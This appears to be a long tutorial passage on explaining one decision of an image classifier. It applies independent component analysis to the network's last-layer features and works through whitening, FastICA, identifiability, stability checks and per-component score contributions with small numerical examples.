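# Explaining one decision of an image classifier with independent component analysis of its hidden features

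## Hidden features and the problem of explaining one decision

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for separating mixed measurements into parts that vary independently. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, illustrate it with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of both voices, and ICA recovers the separate voices from the recordings alone. De la Torre, Valls and colleagues (2018), in *Identification and Visualization of the Underlying Independent Causes*, applied ICA to the numbers inside a neural network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes. They wanted to break the grade of one photograph into a few separate reasons and show where each lay in the photograph.

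### From an image to a class score

A colour image enters a classifier as a grid of pixels, with three numbers at each pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small window of learned weights, called a filter, across this grid. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, whose values are high wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. One layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps. The next layer's filters run over all of those maps together, so they can detect patterns made of simpler patterns. Between layers the network usually sets negative values to zero, and sometimes it also shrinks the maps by replacing each small block with its largest or average value, a step called pooling.

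After a dozen or more such layers, the maps are small, and each position in them summarises a large patch of the original image. The unit that produces the k-th map is the k-th neuron, and fₖ(x, y) is its value at position (x, y). Many networks then average each map over all its positions, which leaves one number per neuron. The list of these numbers is the feature vector f = (f₁, …, fₘ). The retinopathy network turns a photograph of 640 by 640 pixels, about 1.2 million numbers, into a feature vector of 64. General-purpose classifiers keep more. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) examined models including ResNet18, which has 512 numbers in its last hidden layer, ResNet50, which has 2,048, and VGG16, which has 4,096.

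The last step is the simplest. For each class the final layer holds one weight per feature, a₁ to aₘ, and a constant b, and it computes the class score

y = b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ.

The softmax function then turns the scores of all classes into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities therefore equals the difference between their scores. Explanations usually divide up the score rather than the probability because only the score is a plain sum.

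### One decision, as opposed to the model

An explanation of a model describes what is true of it across images, such as which patterns its neurons respond to, which weights are large, or which kinds of image it tends to misclassify. An explanation of a decision accounts for the score that one image received. A neuron can be important to the model but contribute nothing to a particular decision. Suppose that one neuron responds to a type of bleeding and has the largest weight for the class "severe disease". On a photograph without bleeding, its value is zero and it adds nothing to the score, so a neuron with a modest weight may determine the decision.

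Attribution methods divide a network's output for one image among its inputs or hidden features. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) list the usual ones: the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. They note that the parts each method produces add up to the output, at least approximately. The final layer needs no special method because the products aₖfₖ already add up to the score, apart from the constant b.

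A decision is also a choice of one class over others, and the reasons depend on which class is being explained. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a photograph of a domed building, where the evidence for "dome" is in the round upper part and the evidence for "palace" is in the flat lower part. An attribution also explains a score whether or not the score is right.

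### What a heatmap leaves out

The most familiar explanation of a decision is a heatmap that colours the pixels by their importance. Zhou and colleagues' version is easy to follow, because it uses only the sums above. Averaging over positions and weighting by class are both linear operations, so their order does not matter. One can weight the feature maps first:

M(x, y) = a₁f₁(x, y) + … + aₘfₘ(x, y).

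The average of M over all positions is then the class score without b. M, enlarged to the size of the image, is the class activation map. This equality is exact only for networks in which the averaging step feeds directly into the final layer. Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from several older networks to get that arrangement, and in most cases the removal lowered classification performance by one or two per cent.

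The map shows where the evidence is but not what kind it is, because it sums the contributions of all neurons at each position. A position where one neuron found a single pattern worth 6 gets the same colour as a position where two neurons found two different patterns worth 3 each. If one pattern adds 5 and another subtracts 5, the position looks blank, although the network found evidence both for and against the class there.

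Heatmaps from the other attribution methods have the same limitation, as an example from Chormai and colleagues shows. They took a photograph that the VGG16 network scores as "basketball" and computed an ordinary heatmap by layer-wise relevance propagation. Then they divided the same evidence among four groups of directions in a hidden layer, which picked out the court, the players' outfits, their faces, and the ball. A viewer with only the ordinary heatmap cannot tell whether a player is highlighted because of the shirt or the face. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the classifier, since a face is poor evidence that a picture shows basketball.

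### What a list of neurons leaves unclear

The heatmap adds the neurons together. If this is the problem, the obvious remedy is to list each neuron's product aₖfₖ separately, largest first. There are two objections to such a list, and one has held up better over time than the other.

The older objection is that a neuron may not have a single meaning. Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. A reader learns little from a large product for that neuron. *PURE* (2024) gives a rough measure of how common such neurons are in the last hidden layer of ResNet50. For each neuron, it sorts the images that characterise it into two groups by visual similarity and checks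 how much more alike the images within a group become. The gain was large for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons, which suggests that most neurons in the layer are not strongly polysemantic.

In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, including an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent are in the new version. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and Chris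 Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. However, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported compatible results for language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore a weaker argument against the list than they were in 2018, at least for well-built networks.

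The other objection is that neurons overlap, which is a problem even if every neuron has a clear meaning. In the extreme case, two features have the same value on every image, f₁ = f₂. A final layer that computes 3f₁ − f₂ then gives the same scores as one that computes f₁ + f₂, and training could end with either. On an image where both features equal 2, the first layer yields the list "+6, −2" and the second "+2, +2". A reader would conclude from the first list that the second neuron counted against the class, and from the second list that it counted in favor. Only the total is meaningful, and it is 4 in both cases. Real features are seldom exact copies, but the more closely they follow each other, the less a reader can conclude from their separate entries in the list.

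### How much the features overlap

Features are redundant when some can be predicted from others, and trained classifiers have a lot of this redundancy. Nanda and colleagues measured it by picking neurons at random from the last hidden layer, training a new linear classifier on those alone, and comparing it with one trained on the whole layer. For CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier trained on a random fifth of ResNet50's neurons came within 5 per cent of the full layer's accuracy. The share of neurons that can be discarded depends on the task. To keep 90 per cent of the full accuracy, 90 per cent of the neurons can be discarded for CIFAR10, but only 20 per cent for a set of flower photographs in 102 classes. Nanda and colleagues also tried networks whose training discourages correlated neurons, and were surprised to find that the redundancy remained.

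Their test lets the new classifier adapt to the neurons it receives. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes a stricter test without this adaptation. The experimenters set all but a random group of final-layer neurons to zero and measured the network's accuracy with the remaining neurons. Above a certain size, a random group from a wide network performed about as well as a complete network of the same width as the group.

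Another measure of redundancy is the smallest number of values needed to specify where a feature vector lies among all those the network produces. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) reviews estimates of this number, which for the final layer are a tenth of the layer's length or less. The 64 features of the retinopathy network are also redundant. De la Torre and colleagues found that ten directions account for 99 per cent of their variance.

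### Correlation, independence and PCA

That last figure comes from principal component analysis (PCA), the standard tool for compressing redundant data. PCA first subtracts the average from all feature vectors. It then finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. If a few directions account for nearly all the variance, one can describe each image by its position along those few and drop the rest. No other linear summary with the same number of directions has a smaller squared error. But PCA does not take the classes into account, so a direction with little variance may still matter to a decision if the final layer gives it a large weight.

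Positions along the PCA directions are uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. Two quantities u and v are uncorrelated if their covariance, E[uv] − E[u]E[v], is zero, where E stands for the average. This rules out only a straight-line relation, in which v tends to rise or fall as u rises. Independence is a stronger condition. It means that knowing u gives no information about v, or that p(u, v) = p(u)p(v) for all values of u and v.

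Hyvärinen and Oja give a small example of two variables that are uncorrelated but not independent. Let the pair (u, v) take one of four values, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), each with probability one quarter. Both variables average zero and their product uv is always zero, so their covariance is zero and they are uncorrelated. But they are dependent, because v must be 0 when u = 1. If they were independent, the average of u²v² would equal the average of u² times the average of v², which is ½ × ½ = ¼, but it is 0.

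If we replace u and v by their sum and difference, the four pairs become (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), still with equal probability. The sum and difference are therefore independent, like the results of two separate coin tosses. The data consisted of two unrelated parts, and u and v were each a mixture of both. PCA cannot identify these parts because the four points have the same variance in every direction, so the sum and difference fit its criterion no better than u and v or any other pair at right angles. Finding the right pair requires using the shape of the distribution as well as variances and correlations. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, says that ICA differs from PCA in using this shape, specifically how it departs from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution.

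### The proposal

De la Torre and colleagues apply ICA to the feature vectors of all the training images. ICA finds a small number of directions, called components, chosen so that positions along them are as independent as possible. The components are computed once and used for every image. Each new image has one score on each component, and a linear layer trained on these scores replaces the original final layer. The class score is then a short sum with one contribution per component. A heatmap for each component shows where in the image its score arises. For the retinopathy network, three components could replace the 64 features with a small loss of accuracy.

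Such a sum avoids the trouble with the duplicate features, because a component that carries their shared value adds 4 to the score whichever of the two sets of weights training produced. Separate heatmaps also keep apart the evidence that a single map adds together. The components may not be reasons that a doctor would recognise, such as types of lesion, because ICA receives only the feature vectors and has no information about lesions. Whether they are depends on the assumption that the network's features are a linear mixture of the causes, meaning the real factors that shaped the image: f = Ds, where s lists the values of the independent causes and D is a fixed mixing matrix that loses none of them.

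## How ICA separates mixed features

In the ICA model f = Ds, the feature vector f is known for every image, but the causes s and the mixing matrix D are not. The equation alone does not determine them, because any invertible matrix could serve as D, with s equal to its inverse times f. ICA therefore assumes that the causes are independent and looks for an unmixing matrix W that makes the component scores y = Wf, computed from centred features, as independent as possible. Hyvärinen and Oja leave noise out of the basic model because the noise-free model is hard enough to estimate.

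An example with two causes and two features can show the whole computation. Let each cause be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and let D = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The features are then f₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and f₂ = s₁ + 2s₂, and the four combinations of causes give four kinds of image, each a quarter of the data.

| Causes (s₁, s₂) | Features (f₁, f₂) | Whitened PCA scores (z₁, z₂) | Scores after a 45-degree rotation |
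|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, −1.41) | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | (−3, −3) | (−1.41, 0) | (−1, −1) |

ICA sees only the second column. The third and fourth show what it computes from it.

### Centring and whitening

Centring subtracts each feature's average over all images from that feature. In the example, the averages are already zero. With real features, a score of zero after centring means that the image has an average amount of the cause, not that it has none. Adding W times the average feature vector to the scores restores the original zero point.

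Whitening makes the data uncorrelated, with unit variance in every direction. It begins with the covariance matrix, which holds the average product of every pair of centred features. The average of f₁² is 4 + 1 = 5, and the average of f₁f₂ is 2 + 2 = 4, because the terms containing s₁s₂ average to zero. The matrix is therefore [[5, 4], [4, 5]]. Its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, are (1, 1)/√2, the direction of the sum, and (1, −1)/√2, the direction of the difference. Its eigenvalues, 9 and 1, are the variances of the data along those directions.

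These are the PCA directions. The position of an image along the first is 3(s₁ + s₂)/√2, and along the second it is (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Dividing each position by its standard deviation, 3 or 1, gives the whitened data:

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

PCA therefore returns the sum and difference of the causes rather than the causes themselves. Apart from scale, these two scores are the uncorrelated but dependent pair u and v described earlier. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions for PCA to recover the causes. They must be uncorrelated, have unequal variances, and lie at right angles in feature space. This example fails the last two conditions because both causes have variance 1 and their directions, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are only 37 degrees apart.

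Whitening reduces the number of unknowns that ICA has to estimate. Because the causes and the whitened data both have unit variance and no correlations, the matrix that connects them must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Hyvärinen and Oja note that a general mixing matrix for n features has n² unknown entries, while a rotation has n(n − 1)/2 unknown angles. With ten features that is 45 unknowns instead of 100, and with two features it is a single angle.

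If 64 features are so redundant that ten directions account for nearly all their variance, whitening would scale up the tiny fluctuations in the other 54 directions to the same variance as the first ten. Analysts therefore usually drop the directions with the smallest variance before whitening, which often reduces noise and helps keep ICA from fitting accidents of the sample. However, a dropped direction may have carried information about a cause. The choice of how many directions to keep also arose in the retinopathy study.

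### Why mixtures look more Gaussian than their ingredients

Only the rotation remains unknown, and ICA finds it from the shape of the scores' distribution. According to the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a Gaussian distribution, and even a sum of two is usually closer to Gaussian than either one alone. A score that mixes several causes should then look more Gaussian than one that contains a single cause. ICA therefore rotates the axes until the scores look as non-Gaussian as possible.

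Excess kurtosis puts a number on this. For a score y with mean zero and variance one, it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3.

It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for most distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails (super-Gaussian), and negative for flat or two-peaked ones (sub-Gaussian). The kurtosis of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a quantity by q multiplies its kurtosis by q⁴. So if y = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂, with q₁² + q₂² = 1 to keep the variance at one,

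kurt(y) = q₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + q₂⁴ kurt(s₂).

The squares of the weights add up to one, but their fourth powers add up to less than one unless all but one of the weights are zero. Mixing therefore moves kurtosis towards zero. An equal mixture of ten causes with the same kurtosis has a tenth of their kurtosis.

In the example, s⁴ always equals 1, so each cause has an excess kurtosis of 1 − 3 = −2. A PCA score is ±√2 on half the images and 0 on the other half, so its average fourth power is 2 and its excess kurtosis is −1, halfway between a cause's −2 and a Gaussian's 0. A score along an axis turned by an angle θ from the first PCA direction has an excess kurtosis of −2 + cos²(2θ), which is −1 at 0 degrees, −1.5 at 22.5 degrees and −2 at 45 degrees. At 45 degrees the score is (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which is s₁, and the axis at −45 degrees gives s₂.

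Whitening and rotation together make up the unmixing matrix W. In terms of the original features, the two scores are (2f₁ − f₂)/3 and (2f₂ − f₁)/3. The first cause raises both features, but f₂ has a negative weight in the first score because subtracting it removes the second cause's share of f₁. The rows of W therefore contain the weights for computing the scores, while the columns of D show how each cause affects the features.

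The central limit theorem argument is only a heuristic, because a mixture of a strongly non-Gaussian cause and a nearly Gaussian one can be less Gaussian than the nearly Gaussian cause alone. But the method only needs each cause to be a local peak of non-Gaussianity, so that turning the axis slightly away from it makes the score more Gaussian. Cardoso (2020) shows, without using the central limit theorem, that adding a small amount α of a second cause to the first lowers the non-Gaussianity in proportion to α². Hyvärinen and Oja count two such peaks for each cause, one for s and one for −s.

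### From independence to a quantity one can compute

So far non-Gaussianity has stood in for independence, which is what ICA is meant to maximise. The link runs through mutual information, a measure of dependence:

I(y₁, …, yₙ) = H(y₁) + … + H(yₙ) − H(y₁, …, yₙ).

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is. Mutual information is zero if the scores are independent and positive otherwise. In the example, each PCA score takes three values with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The pair of scores takes four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits, and the mutual information is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. The causes have 1 bit of entropy each and 2 bits together, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

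For continuous scores one can rewrite this in terms of negentropy, J(y), which is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance as y minus the entropy of y. A Gaussian has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so negentropy is zero for a Gaussian and positive for anything else. Rotating whitened data does not change the joint entropy, which leaves

I(y₁, …, yₙ) = C − J(y₁) − … − J(yₙ),

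where C is the same for every rotation. The rotation with the least dependent scores is therefore the one with the largest total negentropy. This result justifies the search for non-Gaussian directions.

Negentropy itself is hard to estimate, because it depends on the whole distribution of a score. Kurtosis provides an approximation, J(y) ≈ E[y³]²/12 + kurt(y)²/48, but it is fragile. In a sample of 1,000 scores, a single value of 10 adds 10,000/1,000 = 10 to the average fourth power, enough to outweigh everything else in the data. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as the log-cosh contrast:

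J(y) ∝ (E[log cosh y] − E[log cosh ν])²,

where ν is a standard Gaussian variable. For large values log cosh y grows only about as fast as y, so the same outlier adds less than 0.01 to the average. In the example the average of log cosh is about 0.375 for a Gaussian, 0.389 for a PCA score and 0.434 for a cause, so this contrast also favours the causes.

### The FastICA update

FastICA is an algorithm for finding these peaks. It looks for a direction w of length one in the whitened data, so that the score is w·z. With the log-cosh contrast it uses the derivative g(u) = tanh u and the second derivative g′(u) = 1 − tanh² u, and it proceeds as follows:

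1. Choose a random direction w.
2. Replace w with E[z g(w·z)] − E[g′(w·z)] w, where E is the average over all images.
3. Divide the result by its length.
4. Go back to step 2 until the direction stops changing.

At a peak, the vector E[z g(w·z)] points along w, so the update does not change w's direction. The subtracted term comes from Newton's method, which uses a function's curvature to set the step size, so the user does not have to choose one.

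Suppose the search in the example starts at w = (0.99, 0.14), only 8 degrees from the first PCA direction. The four kinds of image have scores of ±1.40 and ±0.20, which tanh turns into ±0.885 and ±0.197. Averaging z times these values gives (0.626, 0.140), and the average of g′ is 0.589. The new vector is therefore about (0.043, 0.056), which points at 52 degrees. A second update brings it to 44.9 degrees, close to the correct 45. A search that started exactly on the PCA direction would never leave it, because the two causes influence the update equally there. Starting in a random direction avoids this.

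Hyvärinen and Oja report that convergence is cubic, or at least quadratic, when the data fit the model. This means that near the solution, each update roughly cubes or squares the remaining error. Finding several components requires keeping the searches from ending at the same peak. One way is to find the components in turn and, after each update, subtract the new direction's projections onto the directions already found. The other is to update all directions together and then make them perpendicular to one another simultaneously, so that no component has priority.

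### Comon's theorem and what remains undetermined

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, showed that if the causes are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and the mixing matrix is invertible, then any linear transformation of the features that produces independent scores recovers the causes, up to order, sign and scale. Leemann and colleagues restate the theorem for the hidden features of neural networks. They also point out ICA's advantage over PCA: the causes need not lie at right angles.

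As *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) notes, the theorem follows from an older result by Darmois and Skitovich. If two sums of independent quantities are independent, every quantity that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. Two independent scores, each a weighted sum of the causes, can therefore share only Gaussian causes. At most one cause is Gaussian, and sharing exactly one cause would make the scores correlated, so they share none. Each cause therefore appears in only one score. Because the mixing is invertible, there are as many scores as causes, so each score contains exactly one cause.

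ICA cannot determine the scale of a cause, because doubling the cause and halving its column in D gives the same features, so by convention every cause has variance one. ICA also cannot determine the sign, because reversing both the cause and its column leaves the features unchanged. A positive score therefore does not by itself mean that more of something is present in the image. The order of the components is also arbitrary, because the terms of a sum can be added in any order, so being listed first does not make a component the most important, as it would in PCA.

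Two Gaussian causes break the theorem. After whitening, their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the centre. The cloud of points is round, and it looks the same after any rotation. Moreover, the scores along any two perpendicular axes are independent, so a search for independence has nothing to choose between. Kurtosis is zero in every direction. If only one cause is Gaussian, the non-Gaussian causes fix their own directions and the Gaussian one must take the direction that remains.

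The theorem also requires at least as many features as causes. In *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, Wang and Seigal (2024) show that the rule of at most one Gaussian cause is not the right condition when causes outnumber features, and derive the correct one. Other work, such as *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025), relaxes the assumption of independence, which matters for causes that tend to occur together.

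### Whether repeated runs agree

Comon's theorem applies to exact distributions, but an analyst has a limited number of images. Even purely Gaussian data will look slightly non-Gaussian in some direction by chance, and FastICA will return that direction as a component. The excess kurtosis of n Gaussian values varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(24/n), which is 0.49 for 100 images and 0.05 for 10,000. In the smaller sample, a cause whose true excess kurtosis is 0.2 would be indistinguishable from this chance variation.

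Himberg and Hyvärinen (2003), in *Icasso*, give two further reasons why ICA may find different components each time it is run. The algorithm may stop at a poor local optimum. There may also be several equally good optima, since real data never fit the model exactly, and in that case the components are not well defined. PCA does not have this problem, because its result is unique.

Their remedy is to run FastICA many times, each time from a new random direction, on a new bootstrap sample (images drawn at random from the original set, with repeats allowed), or both. This tests whether the components depend on the starting direction or on the particular images. The software then groups the components from all runs by the absolute value of their correlation, so that a component and its sign-flipped copy count as the same. It scores each group by the average similarity inside the group minus the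 average similarity to components outside it. A group scores 1 if its component is identical in every run and has no similarity to any other.

Himberg and Hyvärinen tried this on two minutes of magnetic recordings from a person's head, made with 122 sensors and reduced to 20 dimensions. They ran FastICA 15 times and sorted the 300 resulting components into 20 groups. The recording contained known disturbances from eye movements, the heartbeat, muscle activity from biting, and a digital watch, and all of them were among the seven most stable groups. The fourth most stable group was also clearly reproducible, but they did not know what it was.

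An unstable component is not worth interpreting, but a stable one may still have no recognisable meaning, as that unexplained group shows, or may be a blend of causes. In the two-cause example, PCA returns the same two blends every time, the sum and the difference, apart from their signs. The test remains useful because *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* (2026) still lists noise and local optima among the difficulties of traditional ICA algorithms. Stabilized-ica's *Icasso algorithm* documents a software package that follows the 2003 procedure.

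### Independence or sparsity?

A more basic objection is that the usual algorithms may not be finding independent components at all. *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues, 2009) makes this argument about brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels, and researchers use ICA to separate overlapping patterns of activity. The two most common algorithms were FastICA and Infomax. Infomax users choose the approximate shape of the causes' distributions beforehand, and the standard version assumes heavy tails. Daubechies and colleagues concluded that both algorithms succeed on brain scans because the patterns are sparse, meaning that each is active in only a few voxels.

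They built artificial patterns on a grid of 100 by 100 points, each with high values inside a rectangle and low values outside it. They shifted one rectangle to control how much it overlapped the other, and at one overlap the patterns were exactly independent. When the rectangles covered 15 and 20 per cent of the grid, both algorithms failed to separate the independent patterns but succeeded when the rectangles did not overlap, although the patterns were then dependent. When the rectangles covered 4 and 5 per cent, both algorithms succeeded at every overlap.

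An experiment with three volunteers supported the same conclusion. The volunteers watched two flashing wedges on a disk, and in one condition the overlap made the wedges independent within the disk. The algorithms performed barely better in that condition. In most cases they performed better when the analysis included more of the brain, which made the active voxels a smaller share of the total.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that the distribution of values in the artificial patterns was unsuited to the algorithms tested. High values in a medium-sized rectangle and low values elsewhere produce a distribution with two peaks and a kurtosis close to zero. Standard Infomax is designed for distributions with a single peak and heavy tails, and the version of FastICA that Daubechies and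 colleagues used relies on kurtosis, so both should fail. Calhoun and colleagues repeated the simulation with independent patterns throughout, many random mixing matrices, and a fourth, very large active area. They also added ICA-EBM, which adapts to a wider range of distributions. The table gives their error index, which runs from 0 to 1, with values below 0.1 indicating good separation.

| Active area | Excess kurtosis of the two patterns | Standard Infomax | FastICA | ICA-EBM |
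|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The errors of the two common algorithms follow kurtosis, not the size of the active area. Calhoun and colleagues put most weight on the last row, where the patterns are the least sparse and both algorithms do best. This evidence is weaker than it looks because nearly the whole grid is active, which makes the few inactive points the exceptions. After centring, a pattern with rare low values is as sparse as one with rare high values, and Calhoun and colleagues point out that sparsity depends on the value from which one measures it. The row for large areas is more convincing because its patterns are active on about half the grid, so they are not sparse whether one measures from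 the active or the inactive value. ICA-EBM still separates them almost perfectly.

The two-cause example is also evidence against the sparsity account. Each cause is always +1 or −1, so it is never near zero, yet FastICA finds it in two updates. An algorithm that selected only for heavy tails would choose the sum and difference of the causes, because their kurtosis is −1, which is higher than the causes' −2.

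Daubechies and colleagues also pointed to a data set in which both algorithms separated what they described as sparse Gaussian components. Since ICA cannot separate Gaussians, they attributed the separation to sparsity. But the components were not Gaussian, because each switched at random between a wide and a narrow Gaussian. Calhoun and colleagues measured their excess kurtosis at more than 3, compared with 0 for a Gaussian.

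The reply therefore rebuts the simulations, but it contains no new analysis of the scans with the wedges. Both sides accept that these algorithms can separate causes that are not independent if their distributions have a suitable shape. This matters for hidden features because networks set negative values to zero, and a feature that is zero on most images and large on a few has heavy tails. FastICA may well pick out such rarely active patterns whether or not they are independent. Hyvärinen and Oja explain that if the model does not hold, the algorithm still returns the most non-Gaussian directions, but the scores along them may not be independent. One has to check independence on the scores themselves, for instance with the average of y₁²y₂², which is 1 for independent scores of unit variance.

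## From components to the reasons for one prediction

The last layer of a classifier computes a class score as a weighted sum of features. In the mixing model, each feature is a weighted sum of components, so by substitution the class score is a weighted sum of component scores. From here on, y is again the class score, and c = W(f − f̄) contains the component scores of one image, where f̄ is the average feature vector over the training images.

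Suppose first that ICA returned as many components as there are features. Then W has an inverse, which is the estimated mixing matrix. Its k-th column, dₖ, lists how much each feature changes when the k-th component score rises by one, so f = f̄ + c₁d₁ + … + cₙdₙ. Write a·f for a₁f₁ + … + aₘfₘ. Putting the expression for f into y = b + a·f gives

y = (b + a·f̄) + β₁c₁ + … + βₙcₙ, with βₖ = a·dₖ.

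The product βₖcₖ is component k's contribution to this class's score for this image. The weights βₖ are the same for every image, and only the component scores cₖ change.

In the two-cause example, one class might have the score y = 3f₁ − f₂. ICA recovers the causes, and the columns of D are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The weights on s₁ and s₂ are therefore 3×2 − 1×1 = 5 and 3×1 − 1×2 = 1, so y = 5s₁ + s₂.

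| Causes (s₁, s₂) | Features (f₁, f₂) | Contributions of the features | Contributions of the causes | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | +9, −3 | +5, +1 | 6 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | +3, +1 | +5, −1 | 4 |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −3, −1 | −5, +1 | −4 |
| (−1, −1) | (−3, −3) | −9, +3 | −5, −1 | −6 |

In the second row, the second cause counted against the class, although both features appear to support it. The cause's value of −1 reduced f₁ by 1, which lowered the class's score by 3 points, and reduced f₂ by 2, which raised it by 2, for a net loss of 1 point. The list of features doesn't show this because each feature's entry combines the effects of both causes.

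The class weights act on the features, so computing βₖ requires a column of D, not a row of W. The two are easy to confuse, and using the first row of W, (2, −1)/3, would give a weight of 7/3 instead of 5. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call the row a decoding direction and the column an encoding direction, and point out that calculating a contribution requires both.

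One can also find the same weights by writing the class's weight vector as a combination of the rows of W. In the example, the class weights (3, −1) are 5 times the row (2, −1)/3 plus 1 times the row (−1, 2)/3. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method that breaks down the weight vector of each class in this way, but uses directions learned from labelled images, one for each named concept.

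Because the score is a plain sum, the choice of attribution method hardly matters at this layer. Occlusion replaces one component score with its reference value and records the change in y, which is βₖcₖ. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of y along a path from the reference to the image and multiplies it by the distance travelled, which also gives βₖcₖ because the slope is constant. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) show in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that these methods and two others reach the best possible result on three tests of faithfulness when the decomposition is at the last hidden layer. One test removes components from the most to the least important and measures how fast the score falls.

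### The reference point

The constant b + a·f̄ is the average class score over the training images. The contributions therefore account for the difference between this image's score and the average. If an analyst chooses a reference other than this average, the contributions change but the class score does not.

Suppose a component responds to one type of lesion. Before centring, its score is 2.5 on the fifth of images that show the lesion and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.5 and its variance is one. Its weight for "severe disease" is 4. Measured from the average, the component contributes +8 when the lesion is present and −2 when it is absent. Measured from an image without the lesion, it contributes +10 when the lesion is present and 0 when it is absent, and the constant is 2 points lower. Both accounts are correct. But the statement "the absence of this lesion counted against severe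 disease" depends on comparing the image with the average one, and a reader who does not know the reference may take it for a finding about this patient.

The average also depends on which images are in the sample. *A Deep Learning Interpretable Classifier for Diabetic Retinopathy Disease Grading* (de la Torre, Valls and Puig, 2017) describes a network trained on retina photographs, 74 per cent of which showed no disease. Averaging over a sample with equal numbers of every grade would give a different zero point for the same network.

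Doumanoglou and colleagues propose two useful references: the average and a point of uncertainty. The point of uncertainty lies on the decision boundary of a detector for the concept, so a positive difference from it means that the concept is present and a negative difference means that it is absent. This is closer to how people talk about evidence, but it requires a detector with a threshold, and ICA supplies only a direction. The nearest equivalent for ICA is to look at the distribution of a component's scores and choose a value that marks absence, if the distribution has one.

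A negative contribution means that the component lowered the score compared with the reference. Either the image has more than the reference amount of something that counts against the class, or it has less of something that counts for it. The sign of the component score alone doesn't show which, because ICA leaves the sign arbitrary. If a second run returns the same component reversed, cₖ, dₖ and βₖ all change sign, and the contribution stays the same. Rescaling also leaves it unchanged, since doubling the scores halves the weight. Contributions can therefore be compared between runs and between components, unlike scores or weights taken separately.

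### What dropped components leave over

Analysts usually keep fewer components than there are features. The kept components then rebuild the features only up to a leftover vector r, and the class score becomes

y = (b + a·f̄) + β₁c₁ + … + βₙcₙ + a·r.

The last term is the remainder, the part of the score that the explanation does not assign to any component.

A small r can still leave a large remainder, as the two-cause example shows. The first PCA direction, the sum of the features, holds 90 per cent of the variance, so an analyst might keep only that direction. The class score is the sum of 3(s₁ + s₂), from the kept direction, and 2(s₁ − s₂), from the other. For the image with causes (1, −1), the kept part is 0 and the remainder is 4, which is the entire score.

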